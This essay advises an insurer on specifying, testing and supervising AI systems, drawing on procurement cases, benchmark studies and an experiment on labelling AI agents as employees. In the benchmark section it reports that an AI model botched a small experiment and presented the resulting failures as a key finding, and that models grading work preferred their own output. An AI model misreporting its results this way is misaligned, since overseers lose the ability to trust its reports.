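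Vendors also describe their products in human terms. They sell "assistants" and "agents", and compare a model's intelligence to that of someone with an advanced degree. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that such terms cause trouble in laws and contracts for two reasons. The phrase "AI makes a decision" hides the people who chose the data, set the thresholds and decided to act on the output. Verbs such as "sees" or "recognises" also don't specify what the system must do or how it could fail. A specification that defines the image conditions, performance threshold and error tolerance is more useful than one that requires a system to "see an apple".

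The officer's draft contract contains the requirement "The system shall recognise suspicious repair invoices." A vendor could claim to meet it with a system that caught one fraud a year. The version below uses invented figures but follows Brookings' three headings.

| Part of the specification | Testable wording |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Repair invoices in English or Spanish, scanned or photographed, drawn at random from last year's claims |
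| Performance threshold | The system flags at least 80 per cent of the invoices that investigators confirmed as fraudulent |
| Error tolerance | The system flags no more than 3 per cent of genuine invoices |

Writing the requirement this way lets the officer estimate the investigators' workload, which the vague version did not. Suppose that one invoice in 100 is fraudulent and the department receives 10,000 a year. The system would flag 80 of the 100 fraudulent invoices and 297 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Investigators would have to check all 377 to find the 80 frauds, or about one in five. Before signing, the officer can decide whether the department has enough investigators for that or whether to ask for a tolerance of 1 per cent.

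Brookings also recommends replacing human verbs with operational ones such as "detect", "classify" and "rank". This helps less, because "The system shall detect suspicious invoices" is just as vague as the original. In the experiments by Inie, Hou and their colleagues, swapping human terms for mechanical ones barely changed what people thought of AI. The numbers make the requirement testable, whichever verb it uses. Brookings has a stronger case for reserving "decide" for people and institutions, because a contract that names the claims manager as the person who decides makes clear who must answer for a refused claim. The article supports its advice with argument and examples, but cites no evidence that buyers with better specifications get better systems.

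Governments have started to require testing. In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to test them against metrics and thresholds they have defined in advance. According to Brookings, many American state laws already specify who must test, disclose and monitor a system. General rules can require a test, but they can't determine what error rate an insurer can accept in its claims work.

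### Ed, the Los Angeles schools chatbot

In March 2024 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second largest in the United States, unveiled Ed, a chatbot in the form of a smiling sun that was supposed to help students with their studies and parents with the school system. Education Week (2024) reported that Superintendent Alberto Carvalho said it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before". According to Maginative's *LAUSD's $6 Million AllHere Fiasco*, the district had approved a $6.2 million contract with a start-up called AllHere in June 2023, after competitive bidding. The contract was for two years, with options to renew for three more.

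About three months after the launch, AllHere announced that its chief executive had left and that it had furloughed most of its staff for lack of money. District officials told LA School Report that they took Ed offline because nobody was left at AllHere to supervise it. By then the district had paid the company about $3 million.

The public record contains little evidence that fluent language misled anyone about Ed, though commentators often cite the project as a warning about hype. It failed because the vendor collapsed, and none of these reports includes a measured error rate for Ed's answers. Maginative's writer guesses that AllHere's founder, a Harvard graduate and former teacher, "had the right buzzwords". That would be a familiar way to win a contract, and it depends more on how a person presents herself than on how a chatbot writes. Carvalho's claims for Ed went far beyond any published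 result, but a superintendent might make such claims after a persuasive demonstration or simply to promote a project he had already approved.

An AllHere whistleblower named Whiteley alleged that the company had mishandled student data. He told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the flaws could be fixed, but that starting again might be more efficient because the technology had advanced so much within a year. Carvalho replied that the contract specifically prohibited some of the alleged shortcuts. LA School Report's *Whistleblower* similarly quotes the district as saying that AllHere could not store student data outside the United States without written consent. If the allegations are true, the district had a sound clause but no effective way to check whether the company obeyed it.

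In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with defrauding investors by inflating the company's finances, according to the Heritage Foundation's *AllHere Chatbot Scandal Shows How Not to Deploy AI*. If the charges are true, AllHere also deceived people who read company accounts for a living. Education Week (2026) reports that Carvalho resigned in June 2026 while facing an FBI investigation. Neither the charges nor his resignation reveals why the district chose Ed.

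After the shutdown, officials insisted that the district owned Ed, but the district couldn't run it without AllHere's staff. Even a careful test of Ed's answers wouldn't have revealed this. Before the officer signs a contract with a young company, the insurer should examine that company's finances and work out who would keep the claims system running, or what would replace it, if the company closed.

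### The "robot lawyer"

DoNotPay is a clearer case of an untested claim. The company began in 2015 with a chatbot that helped people fight traffic tickets, and later advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* lists among the company's promises that it could "generate perfectly valid legal documents" and replace the legal industry with AI.

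In September 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, announced a complaint against DoNotPay. It alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality and accuracy of its output. DoNotPay settled, and the final order requires it to pay $193,000 and stop making deceptive claims about its chatbot. According to the FTC's summary, the proposed order also required the company to send a warning to people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and barred it from claiming, without evidence, to substitute for any professional service.

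A legal document can look right to a customer and fail in court, so fluent wording may well have helped make DoNotPay's promises believable. The FTC didn't have to prove that, because its complaint was about missing evidence, and the company settled before any court ruled on the quality of the documents. Unlike the consumers who subscribed to DoNotPay, a company can run a trial before it buys. It can also turn the FTC's two complaints into questions for any vendor, asking whether the vendor has compared the system with people who do this job and whether qualified people marked the results. The officer should ask to see the results as well, because a vendor can answer both questions with a confident yes.

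### Why benchmark scores are not enough

Benchmarks have a major advantage over demonstrations because the answers are scored, but their quality varies. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in one batch of reviews Epoch AI verified one benchmark, judged three to be flawed and couldn't judge four others for lack of information. Even a good benchmark may not measure the work the buyer needs done.

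Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, and treats success on the harder ones as more informative about general ability. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on that index in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models and four others on tasks that Epoch's own staff do, and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and Astra 65 per cent. A buyer who compared the two on the index alone would have missed this 17-point difference on Epoch's own work.

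None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

In the October round of the same project, Hong and colleagues explained that a percentage score is the share of items on a marking scheme that the work satisfied, and that any of this work would have been rejected or sent back if a person had handed it in. The missing items can spoil the rest of the work. For example, GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model, ran a small experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

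In the same project, however, Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. This finding is more useful to a buyer than an average across tasks, because it identifies a job to hand over to AI.

A single index can hide this kind of gap because it averages over different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, which suggest that the models are nearly equal. On software engineering alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167. An insurer that wants a model to write software might reasonably choose a different one from an insurer that wants to calculate reserves.

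Epoch's ranking doesn't carry over to other companies either. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it did badly at software engineering. Neither that set nor Epoch's includes a task involving a dented door. Epoch's October round also had only 11 tasks, so a model that improves from 40 to 90 per cent on one of them raises its average by about 4.5 points.

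### An acceptance test for the claims system

In an acceptance test, a company tries an AI system on the company's own cases and buys or deploys it only if it reaches a pass mark set beforehand. The officer's department can run one in a few weeks, using its years of closed claims.

The department first draws 300 claims at random from the past year and removes anything that reveals their outcomes. A random draw will include the routine claims that vendors leave out of demonstrations, in about the same proportion as the department receives them. The vendor must not see the claims beforehand, because it could tune the system to them. The department should also submit some claims several times, on different days, because the system may answer the same question differently from one day to the next.

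Experienced handlers then write down the correct result for each claim before anyone has seen an answer. A claims department could copy the scheme used by Upwork, the freelance marketplace. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* describes how Upwork tested AI agents on 322 jobs that paying clients had posted and freelancers had completed. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and sorted them into critical, important, optional and pitfall. Doing well on the optional criteria could not make up for missing a critical one. For a claim, the critical criteria might be the right exclusion, the right amount and the right payee, while the tone of the letter would rank lower.

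The current staff work through the same 300 claims. Without their results, a score of 90 per cent for the system means little, because nobody knows whether the department now scores 85 or 97. Managers often underestimate how many mistakes their staff make, so the comparison can favour the system more than they expect.

Graders should not know whether a person or the system produced an answer. The department can put all the answers into one template, remove names and shuffle them. Handlers may still recognise the system's smooth prose. A partial solution is to have them first mark the decision and the amount, on a sheet that contains nothing else, and give them the letter afterwards. The quality of the writing then can't affect those marks. Using another AI system to grade the answers would save time, but it is risky because the models Hong tested preferred their own output to better human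 work.

### Setting the pass mark

The department has to choose the pass mark before it sees any results, or the officer will be tempted to decide that whatever the system scored is good enough. The choice depends on how precisely 300 claims can measure a success rate. For a success rate p measured on n cases, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p at 0.9 and n at 300, this comes to about 0.034, so a system that gets 270 of the 300 claims right has scored 90 per cent, give or take 3.4 percentage points. Halving the margin would take four times as many claims. Dividing the 300 evenly among ten types of claim would leave 30 of each, with a margin of nearly 11 points for each type. It is better to test two or three types properly and withhold approval for the rest than to rely on human projection again by assuming that a system that does well on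 broken windscreens will do well on injuries.

To be confident that the system is right more than 90 per cent of the time, the department needs a pass mark above 270 out of 300, because a system with a true rate of exactly 90 per cent would reach 270 about half the time by luck. With a pass mark of 280, such a system would pass only about 3 per cent of the time, while one with a true rate of 95 per cent would pass about 92 per cent of the time.

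Counting errors still gives a clumsy letter the same weight as a wrongly refused claim. The department should estimate the cost of each kind of error and add a second condition, that the system's mistakes must not cost more than the staff's. In the invented results below, the staff get 270 claims right and the system gets 282.

| Type of error | Cost of each | Staff | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy letter | $20 | 25 errors, $500 | 8 errors, $160 |
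| Overpayment | $600 | 4 errors, $2,400 | 5 errors, $3,000 |
| Valid claim refused | $3,000 | 1 error, $3,000 | 5 errors, $15,000 |
| Total | | 30 errors, $5,900 | 18 errors, $18,160 |

The system meets the accuracy requirement but costs too much. Its errors cost about $61 a claim, against about $20 for the staff. If running it costs $1 a claim, it would be cheaper only if staff time cost more than about $42 a claim. Most of the system's cost in the table comes from five refusals, so instead of accepting or rejecting it outright, the insurer may do better to buy it to approve claims and draft letters, and have a handler check every refusal before it goes out.

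Both comparisons are uncertain. If the system was right and the staff wrong on 26 claims, and the reverse happened on 14, the system's lead is 12 claims, or 4 percentage points. The margin of error is about 4.1 points, so the staff might be just as accurate. The difference in wrongful refusals is even less certain. If the staff and the system were equally likely to refuse a valid claim, the system would still make at least five of the six wrongful refusals about 11 per cent of the time. Expensive mistakes tend to be rare, and 300 ordinary claims contain too few chances to make them. Even a system that refused no valid claim in the test might still do so once in every 100 claims. The department can add a batch of valid claims that are easily mistaken for invalid ones, and report those results separately so that they don't distort the average.

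An acceptance test can also keep a buyer from rejecting a system for a silly answer at the demonstration, if the system then gets 290 of the 300 claims right.

### Trials with staff, and the placebo effect

If handlers will use the system as an assistant, the insurer also needs to know whether they work better with it. Researchers at Aalto University in Finland found a reason to distrust a trial that gives handlers the system for a month and compares their output with the month before.

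Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes an experiment in which participants paired letters that appeared on a screen at varying speeds, once alone and once supposedly with help from an AI system. The researchers told half of them that the system was reliable and would improve their performance, and the other half that it was unreliable and would make their performance worse. There was no AI system, and the supposed help was random. Both groups still worked faster and more attentively when they believed an AI was involved. A second study, run online, gave similar results, and even sceptical participants expected the AI to help. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, concludes that many studies of how people work with AI may have been biased in AI's favour.

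Suppose the handlers settle 10 claims a day before the trial and 12 a day during it. The extra two could come from the system, from the handlers' belief in it, or from a quiet month with simpler claims. The insurer could account for the quiet month by randomly assigning some handlers to a control group that works without the system. That would not account for belief, because only the handlers with the system could work differently because they believe in it. Warning them that the system is unreliable would not remove this effect either, since such a warning made no difference at Aalto.

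The insurer needs a third group, using something that looks like the system, to separate the system's effect from the effect of belief. It could give these handlers the company's existing search tool with the new assistant's name and screen. Suppose the group without any tool settles 10 claims a day, the group with the renamed search tool settles 11, and the group with the real system settles 12. The system would account for only half of the apparent gain. The insurer can do this honestly by telling everyone beforehand that some of them will get a basic version, just as patients in drug trials are told that they may get a placebo. The trial should use closed claims so that no customer's payment depends on the renamed search tool.

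A small firm without enough handlers for three groups can instead compare two vendors' systems under the same neutral name. Handlers should then expect about the same from both, so a difference in output reflects the systems. The firm still won't know how much either system improves on having none.

The effect may be smaller in an office, where staff might settle claims for a month rather than pair letters for a few minutes, or it may fade once the novelty has gone. Even managers who only want their staff to work faster have reason to find out the cause before they pay for a system. If the gain comes from staff believing in the system, a much cheaper one with the same name would produce the same gain.

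## Deploying an AI system: supervision, responsibility and staffing

Suppose the claims system passes its acceptance test for approving claims and drafting letters, and the insurer buys it on condition that a handler checks every refusal. The condition protects customers only if handlers check carefully, which may get harder after they have read a few hundred fluent, mostly correct letters. The chief operating officer must also decide who is responsible for a wrong refusal and how many handlers the department still needs.

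### AI agents as employees

Some companies now introduce AI agents to their staff as colleagues. According to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), Emma Wiles, who studies AI and work at Boston University, came across the practice at a conference in October 2025, where two human resources (HR) executives recommended it as a way to raise productivity. Wiles and three researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) then surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in HR and finance in the United States, Canada and the European Union.

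*Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an account by Krass published by MIT, reports that 31 per cent of respondents said their organisation presented AI as a teammate or employee, and 23 per cent said it listed AI agents on its organisation or work charts. One manager described an agent called Scout as "technically an equivalent peer on your team". Executives may see AI as a colleague even where the chart lists only people. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 76 per cent of executives saw AI agents as more like coworkers than tools.

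Companies hope that such labels will make staff more willing to accept the technology, as BCG's Matthew Kropp explains in Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. The labels can also annoy people. In summer 2024 the software company Lattice, which had laid off 15 per cent of its staff, announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees" like human ones. It withdrew some of the AI employees' "rights" after people objected. Rogelberg's account gives no evidence that Lattice had misjudged what the agents could do.

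### The org-chart experiment

In January 2026, Wiles and the BCG researchers tested whether calling an AI system an employee rather than a tool changes how carefully managers check its work. They gave each manager five documents containing deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review as many as possible. HR managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. The researchers told some managers that they had used an AI tool to draft the documents. They told others that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them. The final sample was 813 managers, after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check.

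The documents were identical, so the writing was equally fluent under every label. Across all the managers, the label made no significant difference. But among managers whose companies already listed AI agents on their charts, those who thought they were checking ALEX-3's work did worse than those who thought they were checking a tool's. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) describes a version of the paper published on 1 July in which error detection fell by about 16 per cent.

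A preliminary draft from March, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, gives the numbers behind that percentage. The 16 per cent is a fall in a score called F1, which combines the share of errors a manager caught with the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors:

F1 = 2 × share caught × share of flags correct ÷ (share caught + share of flags correct)

For example, a manager who catches 7 of 20 errors (35 per cent) and wrongly flags 3 sound passages (so 70 per cent of flags are correct) scores 0.47. In companies with agents on the chart, the average score fell from 0.44 with the AI-tool label to about 0.37 with the AI-employee label. The table gives the draft's averages for the AI-tool label in those companies, and those averages adjusted by the estimated effect of the AI-employee label.

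| Managers whose companies list AI agents on a chart | Told "AI tool" | Told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves, out of 100 | 51 | 42 |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI system, out of 100 | 19 | 27 |

In documents with 100 errors, the label would raise the number that managers missed from 63 to 70. This increase matters, but managers missed most of the errors whichever label they saw. An insurer that relies on handlers to catch the system's mistakes should worry first about the 63 missed errors, then about the extra 7, although the time limit probably made the managers less thorough than they would be at work.

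The additional requests for review were often the right decision, although they look like buck-passing. Kropp told Rogelberg that they create more work for somebody else, and O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, adds that they cancel out the time the agent was meant to save. Nearly everyone asked for another review when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers added a stake. Managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Most managers in these companies had caught well under half, and by the draft's own measure, the AI-employee label made their requests match their performance more often.

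Further reviews could even offset the extra errors that managers miss under the employee label. Suppose that a second reviewer catches 37 per cent of the errors the first one missed, and that managers request second reviews as often as in the table. With the tool label, 63 errors get past the first manager and about 51 remain after the second review. With the employee label, 70 get past the first manager, but about 51 remain because more documents go to a second reviewer. The employee label would then add reviewing time without lowering quality. But if it also sways the second reviewer, who then catches only 30 per cent, about 55 errors remain.

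### Why the label might matter

Wiles explains the effect by comparing the AI system to a spreadsheet. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if they started calling the spreadsheet Steve, Wiles told Dunham, they might eventually become convinced that Steve had made it. One manager in the study described how colleagues talk about an agent named Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Managers may also assume that their company would not have given them a bad AI employee, or that the technical team should handle its mistakes.

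This explanation fits the shift in responsibility shown in the table, but it remains a hypothesis because the researchers did not vary responsibility separately from the label. To test it, they could have told half of the managers reviewing ALEX-3's work that these managers would be held personally responsible for any error, then checked whether the effect disappeared.

Simple anthropomorphism explains the result less well. If managers had treated ALEX-3 like a person, they would have checked its work as they checked Alex's. The human label also produced no comparable fall in accuracy. The researchers conclude that AI employees occupy a "hybrid organizational position", in which managers delegate to them as they would to a person but do not supervise them that way. A human name and voice can make a system seem more human, but managers in this experiment seem to have changed their behaviour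 because of the system's place in the organisation.

People can also check less even when they judge the system correctly. *Delegation and Verification under AI* mathematically models a rational worker who weighs the effort of checking against the personal consequences of a mistake. In this model, small differences between workers can lead to very different behaviour, and some unbiased workers check less than their employer would want.

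An invented example shows how a label could have this effect. Suppose 2 in 100 of the claims system's refusals are wrong, checking a refusal takes effort that the handler values at $8, and taking the blame for a wrong refusal is as bad for the handler as losing $500. If a check always finds the mistake, it saves the handler an average of $10 in blame, so the handler checks. If the system's place on the chart removes a quarter of the blame, the saving falls to $7.50 and the handler stops checking. Each check is still worth $60 to the insurer, because a wrong refusal costs it $3,000.

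### How far to trust the result

The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the comparison between labels is fair within the companies that list AI agents. But they did not assign companies to list agents, so something else about these companies may have made their managers respond to the label. In the March draft, 31 per cent of managers at companies that list agents worked for firms with more than 10,000 employees, compared with 17 per cent of other managers, and they used AI more often. The researchers looked for a similar pattern by company size, by daily AI use and in the technology industry, and found none. Those three explanations are therefore less likely, but others remain possible, such as a habit of light supervision.

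The group is also small, at about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label, if its members returned for the experiment at the same rate as everyone else. The difference between companies with and without agents on the chart was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level for accuracy and requests for review, but only at the weaker 10 per cent level for responsibility.

When researchers divide a sample in many ways, one division will often produce a striking result by chance, so it matters whether they planned this one. The public registration of the study, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the outcomes and the plan to balance the groups by field, by how often managers review work and by how often they use AI. It doesn't mention organisation charts. It refers to a fuller analysis plan that isn't public, so outsiders can't confirm that the researchers planned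 the comparison. The researchers did ask managers about their companies' charts before the experiment, so at least the labels can't have influenced their answers.

The introductions also differed in the system's history, not just its label. According to the March draft, finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while the others read that ALEX-3 had joined their team six months earlier. Managers might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a system they had used for six months. This difference can't easily explain why only some companies' managers reacted, but a repeat of the experiment should give both systems the same history.

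Several reports left out that the finding applies to a minority of the managers studied, those whose companies had agents on the chart. For the rest, the "AI employee" label had no detectable effect on accuracy. O'Donnell writes that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when the work came from an "AI employee", and Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* likewise applies the 16 per cent to managers in general. Even the summary of the BCG researchers' own article, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), gives the 18 per cent without this condition.

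The officer therefore has weak evidence that listing the claims system as an employee would do harm, and no evidence that it would help. The AI-employee label did not make managers more eager to adopt AI, although that was the usual reason for using it. Kropp told Rogelberg that the researchers don't advise companies against naming their systems or putting them on the organization chart, as long as they manage the consequences.

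### The Air Canada ruling

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund, though one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

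In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it could not be held liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that customers had no reason to double-check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

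The decision is often mentioned in discussions of AI, but it isn't evidence that anyone at Air Canada was misled by fluent language. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may not have used AI. The ruling also didn't depend on how human the chatbot seemed, since Rivers would have treated the same error on a static page the same way. A small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and the law could differ in other countries.

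In practice, it is still hard to hold an AI system responsible. People held responsible may have to pay compensation, lose a bonus or explain themselves, and they may take more care next time to avoid this. An AI system has no money or career to lose. The insurer can correct it or switch it off, but somebody at the insurer has to decide to do so. A contract may let the insurer recover some of its losses from the vendor, but the vendor then bears those losses, not the software. When a manager in the experiment assigned ALEX-3 27 out of 100 points of responsibility, nobody could hold the system to that share.

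The tribunal held Air Canada liable to Moffatt but did not say which of the airline's employees should have noticed that the chatbot contradicted the policy page. Each company has to decide who is responsible for catching such errors.

### A named owner

Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible if it does something wrong. Korn Ferry adds that the owner needs minimum standards for reviewing the agent's work, and should review some of it even when the system has flagged no problem. This advice is sensible and follows from the explanation that managers check less when they feel less responsible, but the experiment did not test it.

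The experiment gives some reason to doubt that naming a human supervisor is enough. ALEX-3 reported directly to the manager, yet managers in companies with agents on the organisation chart still assigned themselves less responsibility for its work. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026) similarly argues that most organisations already have a policy, and that putting an executive's name beside "AI governance" on the chart achieves less than they think.

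An owner also needs time and authority. If the claims system decides 200 claims a day and checking one takes ten minutes, checking them all would take more than 33 hours, so the owner would be responsible for decisions they could not have checked. The owner could check 30 randomly chosen claims in five hours. If 2 per cent of the system's decisions are wrong, a day's sample has about a 45 per cent chance of including a mistake, and a week's sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance. The owner also needs the authority to stop the system from paying or refusing claims when the sample reveals a serious problem, without first persuading the executive who bought it.

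The insurer can use the experiment's method to measure how well the checks work. It can tell the handlers that it will add a few letters with known errors to their weekly work, then count how many they catch. If they catch 9 in 10 in the first month and 5 in 10 in the sixth, they have started to rely on the system's good record, and the officer can act on the drop. Knowing about the planted errors will probably also make the handlers read more carefully.

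### Job cuts made in anticipation of AI

Keeping too many handlers after buying the system wastes money, but cutting too many may leave nobody who can recognise a wrong refusal. Many companies have changed their staffing before knowing which mistake they are more likely to make.

In *Economic Maturity for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 top executives in 11 countries. Two per cent of the organisations had made large job cuts tied to AI they had already put to use, while nearly 90 per cent had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of future gains. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only large job cuts and the second includes hiring freezes, but the executives were mostly acting on what they expected AI to do.

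Recent forecasts of this kind have been too high. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount over the next year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. In the 2026 survey, 39 per cent expected a reduction in the coming year. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2025, so this forecast could be more accurate than the last one, but nearly three times as many organisations would have to cut jobs because of AI as did the year before.

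Human projection could explain some of this, if executives who see a system write an excellent report then plan for fewer analysts. No survey has tested that explanation, and some evidence counts against it. Only 9 per cent of the organisations in Davenport and Srinivasan's survey named generative AI as their most valuable type of AI, while half named analytical AI and 40 per cent named rule-based automation. Executives who were overly impressed by fluent language would presumably have ranked generative AI higher.

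Companies also cut jobs for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, and Angelo (2026) reports that many had reduced their workforce whether or not they had adopted AI. Eighty per cent of the companies reported cuts, which did not correlate with higher returns. That doesn't prove the cuts were mistakes, since companies in difficulty tend both to cut jobs and to have poor returns. A chief executive who wants to reduce costs anyway may prefer to tell investors that AI made the cuts possible. It is plausible that executives at some companies made these cuts because they were persuaded by AI's fluency, but this is unsupported as a general explanation.

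A hiring freeze is much easier to undo than redundancies. If the insurer has 40 handlers and loses 4 a year through ordinary turnover, a six-month freeze leaves it with 38, and the officer can hire two people if the system performs poorly. An officer who dismissed ten handlers after the demonstration would have to find and train ten replacements, and would have lost some of the people best able to tell whether the system was working.

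Early talk of job cuts can also lead to under-adoption. In an experiment reported in *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain each watched one of several short videos. Those who saw evidence that AI displaces workers became less willing to adopt it or argue for it, by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. They also planned to employ fewer people. The experiment measured intentions, not decisions, but it suggests that if an executive announces redundancies before a trial, the managers who have to run the trial may want it to fail.

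### Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in the first month, and said this equalled the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company's focus on cutting customer-service costs had gone too far, according to a Bloomberg report cited by People Matters. He later said customers should still be able to reach a person when they needed one.

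Klarna retreated only partly, since it kept its AI assistant. Siemiatkowski blamed the emphasis on cost, and did not say that the company had overestimated the assistant because it wrote well. Fluency may also have played a part, though nothing on record shows that it did. A count of completed chats does not distinguish customers who got the right answer from those who gave up after several polite but wrong ones, and a manager who skimmed the polished transcripts would not notice the problem.

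The Commonwealth Bank of Australia made a smaller cut and reversed it completely. In July 2025 it announced it would eliminate 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August the bank apologised and told the 45 employees they could keep their jobs. It said it had not properly considered everything relevant to the business when it decided the roles were unnecessary.

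Both sides could have been right about the calls. If customers made 20,000 calls a week before the bot and demand then grew by 3,000, a bot that handled 2,000 would still leave staff with 21,000. The bank would still have needed all its staff even though the bot worked as promised. A capable-sounding voice bot might have made managers overconfident, but the bank's explanation suggests a poor forecast of the workload, and there is no evidence here that the bot's fluency misled them.

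Salesforce, which sells AI agents, has not reversed its cuts. CFO Dive reports that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in an August 2025 podcast that the company had reduced its customer-service staff of 9,000 by about 4,000 since it started using AI agents to answer customers. This is a far larger change than the Commonwealth Bank's, and it is probably not just the result of a persuasive demonstration. But the size of the reduction doesn't measure how well the remaining staff and AI agents serve customers, and Benioff has an interest in presenting Salesforce's use of its own product as a success.

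### Measured gains

Experiments that measure the work itself provide better evidence that AI can take it over. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2025) compared advertising teams made up only of people with teams that included AI agents. The agents could edit text, choose images and message their human partners. People rated the advertisements, which then appeared about five million times on the social network X.

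People who worked with an agent each produced 50 per cent more advertisements than people who worked with another person. The text was better but the images were not, and the advertisements were more alike. With agents, a company could therefore produce three-quarters as much with half the staff, or 50 per cent more with the same staff, but it would still want someone who is good at judging images.

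Participants also delegated 17 per cent more when their partner was an AI agent. Ju and Aral suggest that people find it easier to hand work to a machine because they have no relationship or social standing to protect. Delegating helps when the agent is good at the task, as it was with text, but can leave quality unchanged or lower it when the agent isn't. The agent's fluent language was a reasonable guide to how well it would do part of this job, because that part required fluent writing.

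Companies already seem to divide work in this way. In a July 2026 Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said AI now did all or nearly all of a task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, at 7.1 per cent of respondents, followed by reading work documents and maintaining records. Losing one task rarely makes a whole job unnecessary. If 40 handlers spent a quarter of their time on letters and the claims system now drafts every letter, they gain the equivalent of ten people's hours, minus the time they spend checking the drafts. Checking 600 letters a day at five minutes each takes 50 hours, which uses up more than six of those ten people's hours.
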